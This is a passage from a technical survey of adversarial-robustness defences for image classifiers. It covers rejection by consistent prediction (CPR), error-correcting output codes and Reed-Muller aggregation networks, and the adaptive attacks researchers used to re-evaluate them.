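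No other rule would work with a smaller gap. If B's clean input were at 4.9, the number 0.95 would be less than 1 from A, so the classifier would have to answer A, but it would also be less than 4 from B, so the classifier would have to avoid answering A. Chen and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that their bound cannot be improved in general, although the true error can still be well below it for particular classifiers and data.

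In the main example, the original classifier has no clean errors and a margin of at least 3ε/4 on every input. With δ = 1/4, the new classifier rejects inputs within ε/4 of the boundary. A perturbation of up to ε/2 leaves the input at least ε/4 from the boundary, so the new classifier still gives the right answer (leaving aside inputs exactly on the edge of the band). A perturbation of size ε can move the input at most ε/4 past the boundary, which is still inside the band, so the new classifier rejects it. The new classifier's total robust loss is therefore zero for every step loss with α₀ up to one half. The original classifier fails on every input whose margin is between 3ε/4 and ε, so if 30% of inputs are in that range, its loss is 0.30.

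Under a ramp loss the advantage is smaller, and for some inputs it reverses. Suppose t = 2. The new classifier starts to reject an input with a margin of 3ε/4 at a perturbation of ε/2, for a loss of 0.25, compared with 1 for the original classifier. But the original classifier has no loss on an input with a margin just over ε, because the attacker can't reach the boundary, while the new classifier starts to reject that input at a perturbation of about 3ε/4, for a loss of about 0.06. Whether the rejection band reduces the overall loss depends on how many inputs have margins just below ε and how many just above.

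### Searching around each input

Chen and colleagues turn f_δ into a practical defence called consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). Like Palumbo and colleagues' later detector, CPR takes an adversarially trained network and runs PGD from the input, inside a small ball whose radius is called the consistency radius. It rejects the input if the search ends at a point with a different predicted class. The search has no random start, so the same input always gets the same decision.

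Laidlaw and Feizi had already tried this rule. Chen and colleagues added tests with graded rejection penalties and attacks designed to defeat the rule. CPR needs no retraining and doesn't use the penalty, so one network can serve users who value rejections differently.

They used clean validation images to choose a consistency radius at which CPR rejects about 1% of correctly classified images on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The radius was 0.1 on MNIST, a third of the perturbation budget used in training, and 0.0055 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, less than a fifth of the budget. With a larger radius, CPR accepted fewer misclassified images but rejected more images, both clean and perturbed.

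CPR adds computation at test time. A search of m steps takes m forward and m backward passes, plus two forward passes to get the predictions. Chen and colleagues used 10 steps on CIFAR-10 and 20 on MNIST. If a backward pass takes one to two times as long as a forward pass, CPR needs roughly 22 to 32 times the computation of a plain prediction on CIFAR-10, and 42 to 62 times on MNIST.

### Attacks that force a rejection or an accepted error

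To measure the curve, a tester has to attack each image with two aims. The inner attack, as Chen and colleagues call it, searches within αε for a perturbation that CPR rejects. The outer attack searches within the full ε for one that CPR accepts and misclassifies. If either succeeds, the image counts as an error at that α.

The simplest inner attack lowers the network's confidence, because CPR's search will probably find another class near a low-confidence image. Another version lowers the confidence at both the perturbed image and the end point of CPR's search. A third is designed to make the predictions at those two points differ. The best outer attack instead raises the confidence in one wrong class at both points, so that the search finds no disagreement.

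These attacks need a gradient through CPR's own search, which has no simple gradient. Chen and colleagues run the full search to find where it ends, but compute the gradient as if the search had left the image unchanged. This is a reasonable approximation when the consistency radius is small. They run each attack for 200 steps from several starting points and with three step sizes, and count it as successful if any run succeeds.

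On SVHN, CPR on a TRADES network had a robust accuracy with detection of 71.1% under AutoAttack and 62.9% under the best adaptive outer attack. A similar attack damaged CCAT far more. With a budget of 16/255 on SVHN, twice that used in training, CCAT scored 62.3% under the PGD attack that Stutz and colleagues had used and 9.1% under the new attack.

The evidence on accepted errors is better than the evidence on forced rejections. The two outer attacks written for CPR, which try to cause accepted errors, give results within about 3 points of each other on all three datasets. The inner attacks, which try to force rejections, give widely different results on MNIST. When every rejection counted as an error, an adversarially trained network with CPR classified 12.3%, 50.9% and 65.8% of digits correctly under the three inner attacks. Because these results differ so much, an even stronger attack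 may exist.

### What CPR gained and where it lost

The next two tables give the total robust loss, in which lower is better. "Seen" attacks use the training budget, which is 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. "Unseen" attacks use 0.4 and 16/255. The first two methods reject by confidence threshold. The extra-class method is Sheikholeslami and colleagues' detector, trained here with PGD instead of certified bounds. Rectified confidence multiplies the ordinary confidence by a second learned score. The MNIST results are:

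| Method | Seen, step α₀ = 0 | Seen, step α₀ = 0.05 | Seen, ramp t = 2 | Seen, ramp t = 4 | Unseen, step α₀ = 0.05 | Unseen, ramp t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT, threshold | 0.084 | 0.085 | 0.097 | 0.087 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRADES, threshold | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.075 | 0.065 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CCAT | 0.168 | 0.926 | 0.945 | 0.894 | 0.994 | 0.955 |
| Extra class | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
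| Rectified confidence | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.107 | 0.095 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AT, CPR | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.133 | 0.059 | 0.097 | 0.187 |
| TRADES, CPR | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.130 | 0.058 | 0.133 | 0.208 |

And those for CIFAR-10:

| Method | Seen, step α₀ = 0 | Seen, step α₀ = 0.05 | Seen, ramp t = 2 | Seen, ramp t = 4 | Unseen, step α₀ = 0.05 | Unseen, ramp t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT, threshold | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.503 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
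| TRADES, threshold | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.501 | 0.849 | 0.849 |
| CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Extra class | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Rectified confidence | 0.512 | 0.513 | 0.518 | 0.515 | 0.887 | 0.887 |
| AT, CPR | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.443 | 0.435 | 0.829 | 0.836 |
| TRADES, CPR | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.438 | 0.430 | 0.781 | 0.787 |

CCAT's loss rises most under the new measure. Counting rejections within 5% of the budget raises it from 0.168 to 0.926 on MNIST and from 0.723 to 1.000 on CIFAR-10. The other methods' losses barely change, so these methods seldom reject small perturbations of images they would otherwise handle. For the extra-class network, this is because it hardly rejects anything; it rejected no clean MNIST images and 2% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

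CPR's best result is on MNIST at the unseen budget of 0.4, where the networks with confidence thresholds fail on every image and an adversarially trained network with CPR has a loss of just under 0.1. Theorem 1 explains this low loss. With a consistency radius of 0.1, an attacker with a budget of 0.4 has to push the image 0.1 past the boundary, so the original network only needs to be robust up to 0.3, the budget it was trained for. Its measured error at 0.3 was 15.3%, which by the theorem is an upper bound on the loss for any step price with α₀ up to one half.

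For the TRADES network, the measured loss of 0.133 is higher than the corresponding limit of 0.107. With an exact search, the loss could not exceed the limit, so either PGD missed some nearby boundaries or the attacks on the original network missed some errors. Chen and colleagues measured robustness on 1,000 images, so the gap is about 26 images.

The same reasoning explains the modest gain on CIFAR-10. The consistency radius there is about 1.4 steps on the 0-to-255 colour scale, so at a budget of 16 steps the original network would still have to withstand about 14.6, far beyond the 8 it was trained for. With the step price, CPR lowers the best loss from 0.849 to 0.781. Chen and colleagues report a relative reduction of at least 7.3% on CIFAR-10, which comes to about 6 percentage points. At the budget seen in training, CPR lowers the loss by 6 to 7 points.

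CPR rejects a moderate share of clean CIFAR-10 images. On an adversarially trained network it rejected 9.6% of them, against 13.0% for the same network with a confidence threshold. With CPR, the share of clean images classified correctly fell from 84.8% to about 80.5%, and the share misclassified fell from 15.2% to about 9.9%.

Under the ramp price with t = 2, CPR has a higher loss on MNIST at the seen budget than TRADES with a threshold, at 0.130 to 0.133 against 0.075. With t = 1 the gap is larger, at 0.292 against 0.095. Adversarial training already corrects most MNIST perturbations of up to 0.3, so rejection can prevent few further errors, and CPR rejects many large perturbations that the original network would have classified correctly. These correspond to the inputs with margins just over ε in the earlier example. The exact losses are uncertain because Chen and colleagues measured the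 upper half of the curve only at α = 0.5 and α = 1 and drew a straight line between them.

The difference between the datasets is plainer if every rejection has the same loss c, whatever the perturbation, and every error has a loss of 1. At the seen budget on MNIST, an attacker can cause a rejection or an error on at least 87.7% of digits when the adversarially trained network uses CPR, and an error on 15.3% when it doesn't. By the definition of total robust loss, CPR is then worth using only if c is below about 0.14, which means an error is at least seven times as bad as a rejection. On CIFAR-10 the figures are at least 55.6% with CPR and 52.4% without, and CPR is worth using at any c up to about 0.7. Both thresholds are rough, because stronger inner attacks would lower them.

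CPR also can't correct the original network's errors on perturbed images, because it returns that network's predicted class whenever it accepts an input.

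## Output codes as a defence before rejection was added

An error-correcting output code can correct some of the errors its networks make. Dietterich and Bakiri proposed such codes for classifiers in the 1990s, and most later work used them with decision trees and small neural networks to improve accuracy on ordinary data. From 2019, several groups used them to protect deep networks against adversarial perturbations. These defences looked excellent in the first tests, but stronger attacks defeated them.

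### Many two-way questions

Each bit of a codeword stands for a two-way question about the input, such as whether a photograph shows a cat, deer, ship or truck rather than one of the other six CIFAR-10 classes. A separate output is trained to predict each bit. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (Song, Kang and Tay, 2021) gives a small example with three classes, labelled A, B and C here.

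| Class | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rows determine how many errors the code can handle, and the columns determine how likely the errors are to occur together. Bits 3 and 4 both separate A from the other two classes, with opposite labels, so a perturbation that flips one will probably flip the other. The codewords for A and B differ in three bits, but an attacker who can flip bits 3 and 4 together needs only two separate successes to change all three.

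An ordinary classifier with one output per class also uses a code, in which each codeword has a single 1. Any two of these codewords differ in only two bits, so the code cannot correct any errors. A good 16-bit code for ten classes has a minimum distance of 8 and can correct any three errors. An attacker has to flip at least four bits, and four are enough only if all of them are among the bits that separate the true class from one particular rival. Designers expected this to protect the classifier because a single perturbation would have to flip all these bits at once, although the outputs were trained on different tasks.

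The expected protection depends on how often each bit flips and whether the bits flip together. Suppose an attack flips each of the 16 bits with probability 5%. If the flips are independent, the number of flipped bits exceeds the limit of three on only 0.7% of images, but if all the bits flip together, it exceeds the limit on 5%. At a flip probability of 30%, the limit is exceeded on 75% of images if the flips are independent, but on only 30% if all the bits flip together. Independence therefore helps only when the individual bits are hard to flip. A real attacker also searches for a perturbation that flips a useful set of bits, so average flip rates overstate the protection.

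### Hadamard codes and the first results

Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, took their codewords from Hadamard matrices. These are square arrays of +1 and −1 in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. With 16 bits, any two codewords differ in 8 positions, the largest minimum distance possible for ten classes.

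They also replaced the softmax layer. Their network passes each raw output z through the function tanh, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. The decoder then gives class k a probability based on how well the outputs match its codeword Cₖ:

p(k) = max( tanh(z)·Cₖ, 0 ) / Σᵢ max( tanh(z)·Cᵢ, 0 )

The dot product multiplies the two strings position by position and adds up the results. If the outputs match the codeword for "cat" exactly, "cat" scores 16, every other class scores 0, and the probability of "cat" is 1. If an attacker completely flips four of the eight bits that separate "cat" from "dog", both classes score 8, and neither can have a probability above one half. A softmax layer is uncertain only when its top scores are nearly equal. The code is uncertain over a much wider region, which the attacker has to cross to get a confident wrong answer.

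Verma and Swami argue that crossing this region takes a larger change to the image, because the raw outputs have to move further. The argument holds only if the coded outputs are no more sensitive to pixel changes than ordinary outputs. They observed this on several datasets but did not prove it.

Their last change was to divide the bits among four networks with no shared weights, to make errors less correlated. However, an attack that flips every output of one network still causes more errors than the code is guaranteed to correct. With 16 bits, each network produces four, and the code is guaranteed to correct only three. Longer codes have the same problem. With 32 bits, each network produces eight, and the guarantee covers seven.

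The table gives the accuracy, in percent, that Verma and Swami reported under PGD with L∞ budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.031 (about 8/255) on CIFAR-10. They used adversarial training only for the network in the last row, which is Mądry and colleagues' model.

| Design | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax network | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| 16-bit code, one network | 42.1 | 9.9 |
| One output per class, separate networks | 38.2 | 10.0 |
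| 16-bit code, four networks | 92.9 | 51.5 |
| 32-bit code, four networks | 89.8 | 57.4 |
| 64-bit code, four networks | – | 60.1 |
| Adversarially trained network | 92.5 | 47.0 |

On CIFAR-10, neither the code nor the separate networks helped much alone, but together they did better than adversarial training, with higher clean accuracy and far fewer weights. The coded networks also seemed well suited to rejection, since they often had low confidence on attacked images and random noise. On MNIST, the 16-bit version had confidence below 0.9 on 98.8% of noise images, compared with 27% for the softmax network.

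### What the first tests missed

Tramèr and colleagues chose this defence as one of their thirteen targets. They were suspicious of its accuracy of nearly 40% on MNIST at a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square. A classifier can be right on at most about a tenth of identical images from ten classes, so the attack must have missed perturbations that existed. Verma and Swami had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same curve, because accuracy eventually fell towards zero as the budget grew.

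The defence's code squeezed the outputs, took a logarithm and applied a softmax, and the attack's loss then took another logarithm. This sequence is numerically unstable, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that it kept PGD from getting useful gradients. They removed the squeezing function and the first logarithm, and switched to a loss based on the difference between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. With these changes, the attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 20%.

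They then aimed the attack at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, restarted it five times for each, and counted it as successful if it worked at any step, not only the last. These techniques, none of them new, brought accuracy below 5%. The original tests had measured how hard it was to differentiate the decoder, a difficulty that an attacker can work around.

A second attack did not use the decoder. In *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020) chose a wrong class at random for each image and pushed the raw outputs towards that class's codeword, working at each step on the output that matched it least. Their networks had a separate branch for each bit after six shared layers. The weak links between bits were supposed to protect the classifier, but they also let the attacker change one bit at a time while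 the others hardly moved.

The next table compares this attack with a Carlini–Wagner attack on an ordinary network, using 300 images per dataset. It shows the typical size of the change to a pixel value on the 0-to-255 scale, calculated from the reported distortion of the successful attacks.

| Dataset | Code length | Success against the code | Success against an ordinary network | Change, code | Change, ordinary network |
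|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 98.6% | 100% | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Traffic signs (32 classes) | 32 | 93.3% | 81.5% | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| MNIST | 16 | 72.3% | 78.0% | 19.5 | 13.9 |

With the code, the attacker had to change the image roughly 20% to 50% more. These percentages are only a rough guide because the columns compare different attacks, but they support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the gain in security is minor. All these attacks had to make the classifier choose one specific wrong class, which is harder than making it choose any wrong class.

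In the same experiments, low confidence did not reliably expose attacked images. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues ran the attack until every output matched the wrong codeword by a set margin. At the largest margin, the attack succeeded on 82.7% of images, with a typical change of about 4 colour steps. Average confidence in the wrong class was then 0.993, compared with 0.908 in the right class on clean images, and no confidence threshold could separate the two groups.

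Tramèr and colleagues left as an exercise for readers whether the defence would be more robust if it returned a class only when all the bits agreed with that class's codeword, and rejected everything else. In Zhang and colleagues' high-margin attacks, every bit agreed with the wrong codeword, so even this rule would have accepted the images. The answer could be different for networks that share no layers, or for an attacker with a small fixed budget.

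The code also gave little protection against attackers who cannot see the network's weights. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested Verma and Swami's defence and eight others with transfer attacks, which craft adversarial examples on a substitute network. Their stronger attacker trains the substitute on labels obtained by querying the defended model. On CIFAR-10, the coded networks did worse than an undefended network against every version of this attacker except the weakest, which had only 1% of the training data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey-scale pictures of clothing, they did 6.8 percentage points better on average. Transfer attacks need no gradients from the defence, so their success is separate evidence that the original robustness came from misleading gradients.

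Only two of the nine defences improved accuracy by more than 25 points on CIFAR-10 against any of these attacks, and both can reject inputs. One of them, Buffer Zones, gives each of several networks a differently transformed image and rejects the input unless they all predict the same class. It raised accuracy by 66.7 points against one attack but lowered accuracy on clean images by 17 points. Mahmood and colleagues point out that rejection also leaves this kind of attacker with less data for training the substitute, because rejected images get no class label.

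### A separate classifier for every bit

Song and colleagues trained 30 binary classifiers, one for each bit, instead of four networks with several bits each. They chose the code by simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes and gradually becomes less likely to accept bad ones. The search spread apart both the rows, measured by Hamming distance, and the columns, measured by how little one split of the classes reveals about another. By the column measure, bits 3 and 4 in the small example have distance zero, although they differ in every row.

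The training loss also includes a term that favours less confident predictions from each classifier, which has the same effect as softening its labels. Song and colleagues intended this term to make the classifiers more diverse. In a 10-bit version, removing it cut accuracy under PGD from 41.2% to 17.0%.

The 30 classifiers share most of their layers. Each is based on a network with nine main blocks, and all 30 use the same first eight blocks and the same final layer. An attacker who distorts the eighth block's output features therefore changes the input to every classifier's ninth block at once. Song and colleagues found that perturbations made against one bit rarely fooled another. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because an open-box attacker can search for one perturbation that fools many bits together.

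Song and colleagues reported 71.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a budget of 0.04, without adversarial training. Two years later, researchers found it hard to exceed 67% with even the best adversarially trained networks, at a smaller budget. Song and colleagues knew of the attack by Tramèr and colleagues, and they avoided the unstable logarithm and changed the loss. But their version of PGD left Verma and Swami's 16-bit network with 63.1% accuracy, more than the 51.5% Verma and Swami had reported at a smaller budget. The attack was therefore too weak to show much about the new network's robustness. None of the re-evaluations described here included an attack on Song and colleagues' network, so its true robustness remains unknown.

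Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, tested how much sharing layers between bits reduces robustness. They compared codes in which each bit had its own complete network with codes in which two or four bits shared most of their layers. Their attacks used 200 steps of PGD, with and without the tanh function and with two different losses. Some attacks also kept the last successful perturbation instead of the final one, and this change alone lowered the accuracy of the independent 16-bit design from 41.1% to 26.4%.

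The table gives the lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10 under any of their L∞ attacks at a budget of 0.031, in percent.

| Code length | Four bits share layers | Two bits share layers | Every bit independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.4 | 7.1 | 26.4 |
| 32 | 3.3 | 11.7 | 25.0 |
| 64 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 23.6 |

Using independent networks explains most of the remaining robustness, but it lowers clean accuracy by about 3 points and requires a full network for every bit. Independent networks aren't enough without the code. When 16 of them learned the ordinary ten-class task and combined their votes, at least one attack reduced their accuracy almost to zero. Training each network on a different bit seems to matter as much as giving it separate weights.

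Longer independent codes did slightly worse, even though a 64-bit code with a minimum distance of 32 can correct 15 errors and a 16-bit code with a minimum distance of 8 can correct only three. Philippon and Gagné attribute this to similarity between the columns, each of which splits the ten classes into two groups. Only a limited number of these splits differ clearly from one another, and the 64-bit code contained pairs of columns that differed for a single class. Networks trained on such similar columns are likely to make the same mistakes, so much of the added length does not help correct errors.

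Song and colleagues had found that sharing layers had the opposite effect. Their network scored 71.6% with shared layers and 51.1% without, and they attributed the gap to overfitting, since the unshared version had 17 times as many weights and lower clean accuracy. Philippon and Gagné's result is more convincing because their attacks were strong enough to reduce shared designs to a few percent. But they did not target each wrong class in turn or use several restarts, and Tramèr and colleagues had needed both to get below 5%, so the 26.4% could still fall.

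Philippon and Gagné also counted how many bits each attack had flipped. In the designs with shared layers, the counts peaked at the minimum distance of the code, which suggests that the attacks often turned one codeword into another. A decoder that rejects damaged codewords would accept many of those strings. In the independent 16-bit design, the counts were more spread out, with a small peak near four flips, the fewest that can defeat the decoder. Strings that far from any codeword are easy to reject. However, flipping more bits than necessary did not help these attacks succeed, so the counts don't show whether an attacker who aimed for another codeword could reach it.

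### Adversarial training and learned codes

Adversarial training can be combined with an output code in two ways. Song and colleagues used the simpler one, attacking the whole classifier and training every bit on the resulting image. Philippon and Gagné argue that this wastes much of the training. Fooling the 16-bit classifier may take only four wrong bits, so the other twelve networks may be training on a perturbation that isn't adversarial for them. They instead attacked each network separately and trained it on its own perturbed images.

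With two attack steps per training image, this raised accuracy under PGD from 34.2% to 41.6% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at about 81%. With five steps, accuracy under PGD reached 44.2%, but clean accuracy fell to 75.2%. With training on whole-classifier attacks, PGD accuracy never exceeded 36.4%, even with more steps.

Philippon and Gagné did not compare these figures with those of a single adversarially trained network. Mądry and colleagues' network did slightly better under PGD at about the same budget, and clearly better on clean images. The comparison is rough, because that network was much larger and faced a different version of PGD, but it gives no evidence that a code of 16 adversarially trained networks corrects more attacked images than one well-trained network.

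A newer approach learns the codewords from the data. In *Contrastive ECOC*, Chou and Chen (2025) train a network to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images. They then use the average output for each class as its codeword. Additional losses push the codewords apart and discourage different positions from carrying the same information. The learned codewords consist of real numbers, and the decoder compares them by angle, so the guarantee of correcting a fixed number of flipped bits no longer applies directly.

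The most robust of Chou and Chen's three versions trains a new network to match a learned code. Its accuracy under PGD was 14.5% on CIFAR-10, 35.1% on Fashion-MNIST and 13.0% on traffic signs, compared with 0%, 7.8% and 1.8% for an ordinary network. However, its clean accuracy on traffic signs was only 57.9%, compared with 92% for the ordinary network. Another version kept 90.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but had only 3.2% accuracy under PGD. Chou and Chen used only PGD and a one-step attack, so even these modest gains still need to be tested against an attack designed for the learned code, given the history of Hadamard codes.

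### Rejection rules from before deep learning

None of these defences has a decoder that abstains when a string is too far from every codeword, although the idea was already more than ten years old. *A Framework for Multiclass Reject in ECOC Classification Systems* (Marrocco, Simeone and Tortorella, 2007) proposed two rejection rules and a combination of them.

The external rule uses only the finished string. It finds the nearest codeword and rejects the input if that codeword's Hamming distance from the string is at least a set threshold. With a threshold of 1, the decoder accepts only exact codewords, which is the rule in Tramèr and colleagues' exercise. With a threshold of 3, it would correct one or two errors and reject anything worse.

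The internal rule lets each binary classifier abstain. If its output is too close to 0.5, the decoder treats that bit as an erasure, meaning a bit known to be missing. A code of minimum distance d still gives the right class after ν wrong bits and μ erasures as long as

2ν + μ < d

With a minimum distance of d = 8, the code can correct three wrong bits, or seven erasures, or two wrong bits and three erasures. A wrong bit uses up twice as much of the distance as an erasure because its position is unknown. Erasing doubtful bits therefore helps if more than half of them were wrong. Marrocco and colleagues' formula for this condition has its inequality reversed, but their explanation in words is correct. The decoder fills the erased bits with all zeros and then with all ones, finds the nearest codeword each time, and keeps the one that better matches the bits that were not erased. If the two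 match equally well, it rejects the input.

The combined rule erases doubtful bits, then rejects the input if the remaining bits are too far from the chosen codeword. Marrocco and colleagues tested all three rules on four small datasets with 6 to 11 classes, using codes of 14 to 31 bits and boosted decision trees. The external and internal rules performed about equally well. The combined rule made fewer errors at the same rejection rate, except on one dataset when the classifier rejected less than about 18% of inputs.

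The same group later used codes with more structure. In *Embedding Reject Option in ECOC Through LDPC Codes* (Marrocco, Simeone and Tortorella, 2007), the codewords satisfy a set of parity checks, each of which requires a few particular bits to contain an even number of ones. If one bit in a check is missing, it can be worked out from the others, and filling it in may make another check solvable. *Exploiting Coding Theory for Classification* (Marrocco and Tortorella, 2016) extended this to a system with separate procedures for correcting wrong bits and recovering rejected ones. Another extension, *Two Stage Reject Rule for ECOC Classification Systems* (Simeone, Marrocco and Tortorella, 2011), applies rejection to both the individual classifiers and the final decision when the decoder uses a loss function instead of counting wrong bits.

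Fentham and colleagues describe their Reed-Muller classifier as the first, to their knowledge, to combine correction with rejection. This is wrong as a general claim about classifiers, since the external rule of 2007 already does both. But Marrocco and colleagues tested their rules on ordinary data, where errors come from hard examples and imperfect training, not on inputs that an attacker had altered to produce a valid but wrong codeword.

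## How a Reed-Muller network corrects or rejects an input

Fentham and colleagues call their classifier a Reed-Muller Aggregation Network, or RMAggNet. Each class has a codeword from a Reed-Muller code, and a separate network predicts each bit. The decoder may correct up to a set number of wrong bits, called EC. If no class's codeword lies within EC bits of the predicted string, RMAggNet rejects the input.

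### Codewords from polynomials

David Muller discovered Reed-Muller codes in 1954, and Irving Reed published the first efficient way to decode them. Engineers have since used them in deep-space communication. They suit a classifier because two whole numbers, m and r, determine the length, number and spacing of the codewords.

The construction uses polynomials in m variables, each of which is 0 or 1. Arithmetic is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. No variable needs a power above one, because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. The polynomials have degree at most r, meaning that no term multiplies more than r variables. Each polynomial's codeword is the list of its values at all 2^m inputs, which *Linear Code Conversion in the Merge Regime* (2026) orders from 00…0 to 11…1.

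With m = 3 and r = 1, every polynomial has the form

p = c₀ + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃

and the inputs run 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111. The polynomial z₁ has the value 0 at the first four inputs and 1 at the last four, so its codeword is 00001111. In the same way, z₂ gives 00110011, z₃ gives 01010101 and the constant 1 gives 11111111. Adding polynomials adds their codewords bit by bit, so z₁ + z₂ gives 00111100. Each of the four coefficients can be 0 or 1, which makes 16 codewords.

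In general, there are C(m, i) ways to choose i variables to multiply together, so the number of coefficients is

k = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, r)

and the code has 2^k codewords. Coding theorists call k the message length, because the coefficients can carry a message of k bits. In a classifier the message is just the identity of the class, so the only requirement is that 2^k is at least the number of classes.

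The minimum distance is d = 2^(m−r). To see why, note that the sum of two codewords has a 1 exactly where they differ, and that this sum is itself a codeword. The minimum distance is therefore the smallest number of 1s in any codeword other than 00…0. *Reed-Muller Codes* (2020) derives it by splitting a polynomial into the terms without the last variable and the terms with it:

f = g + z_m · h

Here g has degree at most r, h has degree at most r − 1, and both use only m − 1 variables. Let u and v be the codewords of g and h. The values of f are u where z_m = 0 and u + v where z_m = 1.

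Suppose the formula holds for m − 1 variables. If h is zero, both halves of the codeword equal u, so the codeword has at least 2 · 2^(m−1−r) = 2^(m−r) ones. If h is not zero, exactly one of u and u + v has a 1 wherever v has a 1, so the codeword has at least as many ones as v, which has at least 2^((m−1)−(r−1)) = 2^(m−r). The product of r variables reaches this minimum because it equals 1 only when all r variables do.

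When r = 1, changing one variable in a non-constant polynomial always changes its value if that variable appears in it, so the polynomial equals 1 at exactly half of the inputs. Any two codewords therefore differ in exactly half of their positions or in all of them. The codewords are the rows of a standard Hadamard matrix and their complements. A 16-bit RMAggNet with r = 1 has the same minimum distance, 8, as Verma and Swami's 16-bit code, so any advantage has to come from its decoder and its separate networks.

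The notation [n, k, d] gives a code's length, message length and minimum distance. Setting m = 4 and r = 1 gives n = 16, k = 1 + 4 = 5 and d = 2³ = 8, so the code is [16,5,8]. With m = 5 and r = 1, the same formulas give [32,6,16]. The table lists some options for a classifier with ten classes. The highest EC is ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋, the number of errors the code is guaranteed to correct.

| m | r | Code | Codewords available | Highest EC |
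|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | [8,4,4] | 16 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | [16,5,8] | 32 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | [16,11,4] | 2,048 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | [32,6,16] | 64 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | [32,16,8] | 65,536 | 3 |

Raising r adds codewords and halves the guaranteed distance. Ten classes already fit into a code with r = 1, so a higher r would give up distance for codewords they don't need. Ten codewords drawn from the 2,048 might lie more than 4 bits apart, but the code doesn't guarantee it. Fentham and colleagues chose [16,5,8] for MNIST and CIFAR-10. EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits, has 47 classes, more than the 32 codewords of [16,5,8], so they used [32,6,16] for it.

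### One network for each bit

The codewords are assigned to the classes in random order. Each network trains on the whole training set, with each example labelled by its class's bit at one position in the codeword. With this random assignment, each network learns to recognise roughly half of the classes. The networks train independently and share no layers, unlike Song and colleagues' 30 classifiers.

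Four classes are enough to show the whole process with the length-8 code. Let the codewords be 00001111 for A, 00110011 for B, 01010101 for C and 11111111 for D. Each network's task is to predict the bit at one position of the codeword for the input's class.

| Network | Classes it should label 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | D |
| 2 | C, D |
| 3 | B, D |
| 4 | B, C, D |
| 5 | A, D |
| 6 | A, C, D |
| 7 | A, B, D |
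| 8 | A, B, C, D |

Network 8 has nothing to learn because all four codewords end in 1. The other seven networks cover every way to split four classes into two groups.

To classify an image, RMAggNet passes it to all the networks, and each returns a number. A network's bit is 1 if its number is at least a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. Fentham and colleagues set τ to 0.5, because a higher value would produce more 0s and a lower one more 1s. τ turns outputs into bits and, unlike a confidence threshold, does not determine whether the input is rejected.

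The decoder returns the class whose codeword matches the string exactly. If there is none, it computes the Hamming distance from the string to each class's codeword and returns the class whose codeword is within EC bits. At most one class can qualify, because EC never exceeds ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋. If no class qualifies, the decoder outputs ⊥. RMAggNet also rejects a string that matches a codeword assigned to no class, because the decoder compares the string only with class codewords.

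RMAggNet's rule is the external rule of Marrocco and colleagues with the distance threshold set to EC + 1. They allow thresholds up to half the codeword length, which is beyond the point where the code guarantees a unique answer, while RMAggNet corrects errors only within that limit.

RMAggNet also leaves out their internal rule, which erases doubtful bits, so outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. If a 16-bit network gets four bits wrong, all with outputs close to 0.5, RMAggNet rejects the image even at EC 3. A decoder that erased only those four bits could still recover the class, because four erasures are fewer than the minimum distance of 8. Erasure would help less against an attacker who pushes the outputs well past 0.5, as Zhang and colleagues did.

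### A correction, a rejection and an error

The next table decodes four strings from the small example. Here d = 4, so EC can be 0 or 1. The middle column gives each string's distances from A, B, C and D, in that order.

| Predicted string | Distances | Output at EC 0 | Output at EC 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00001111 | 0, 4, 4, 4 | A | A |
| 00001101 | 1, 5, 3, 5 | ⊥ | A |
| 00000011 | 2, 2, 4, 6 | ⊥ | ⊥ |
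| 00110111 | 3, 1, 3, 3 | ⊥ | B |

In the second row, network 7 disagrees with the codeword for A. With one bit of correction, the decoder changes 00001101 to 00001111 and returns A.

The string 00000011 differs by two bits from both 00001111 (class A) and 00110011 (class B). If the image belongs to A, networks 5 and 6 are wrong, and if it belongs to B, networks 3 and 4 are wrong. A decoder that always returns the nearest class would have to choose between them arbitrarily, while RMAggNet rejects the image at both settings.

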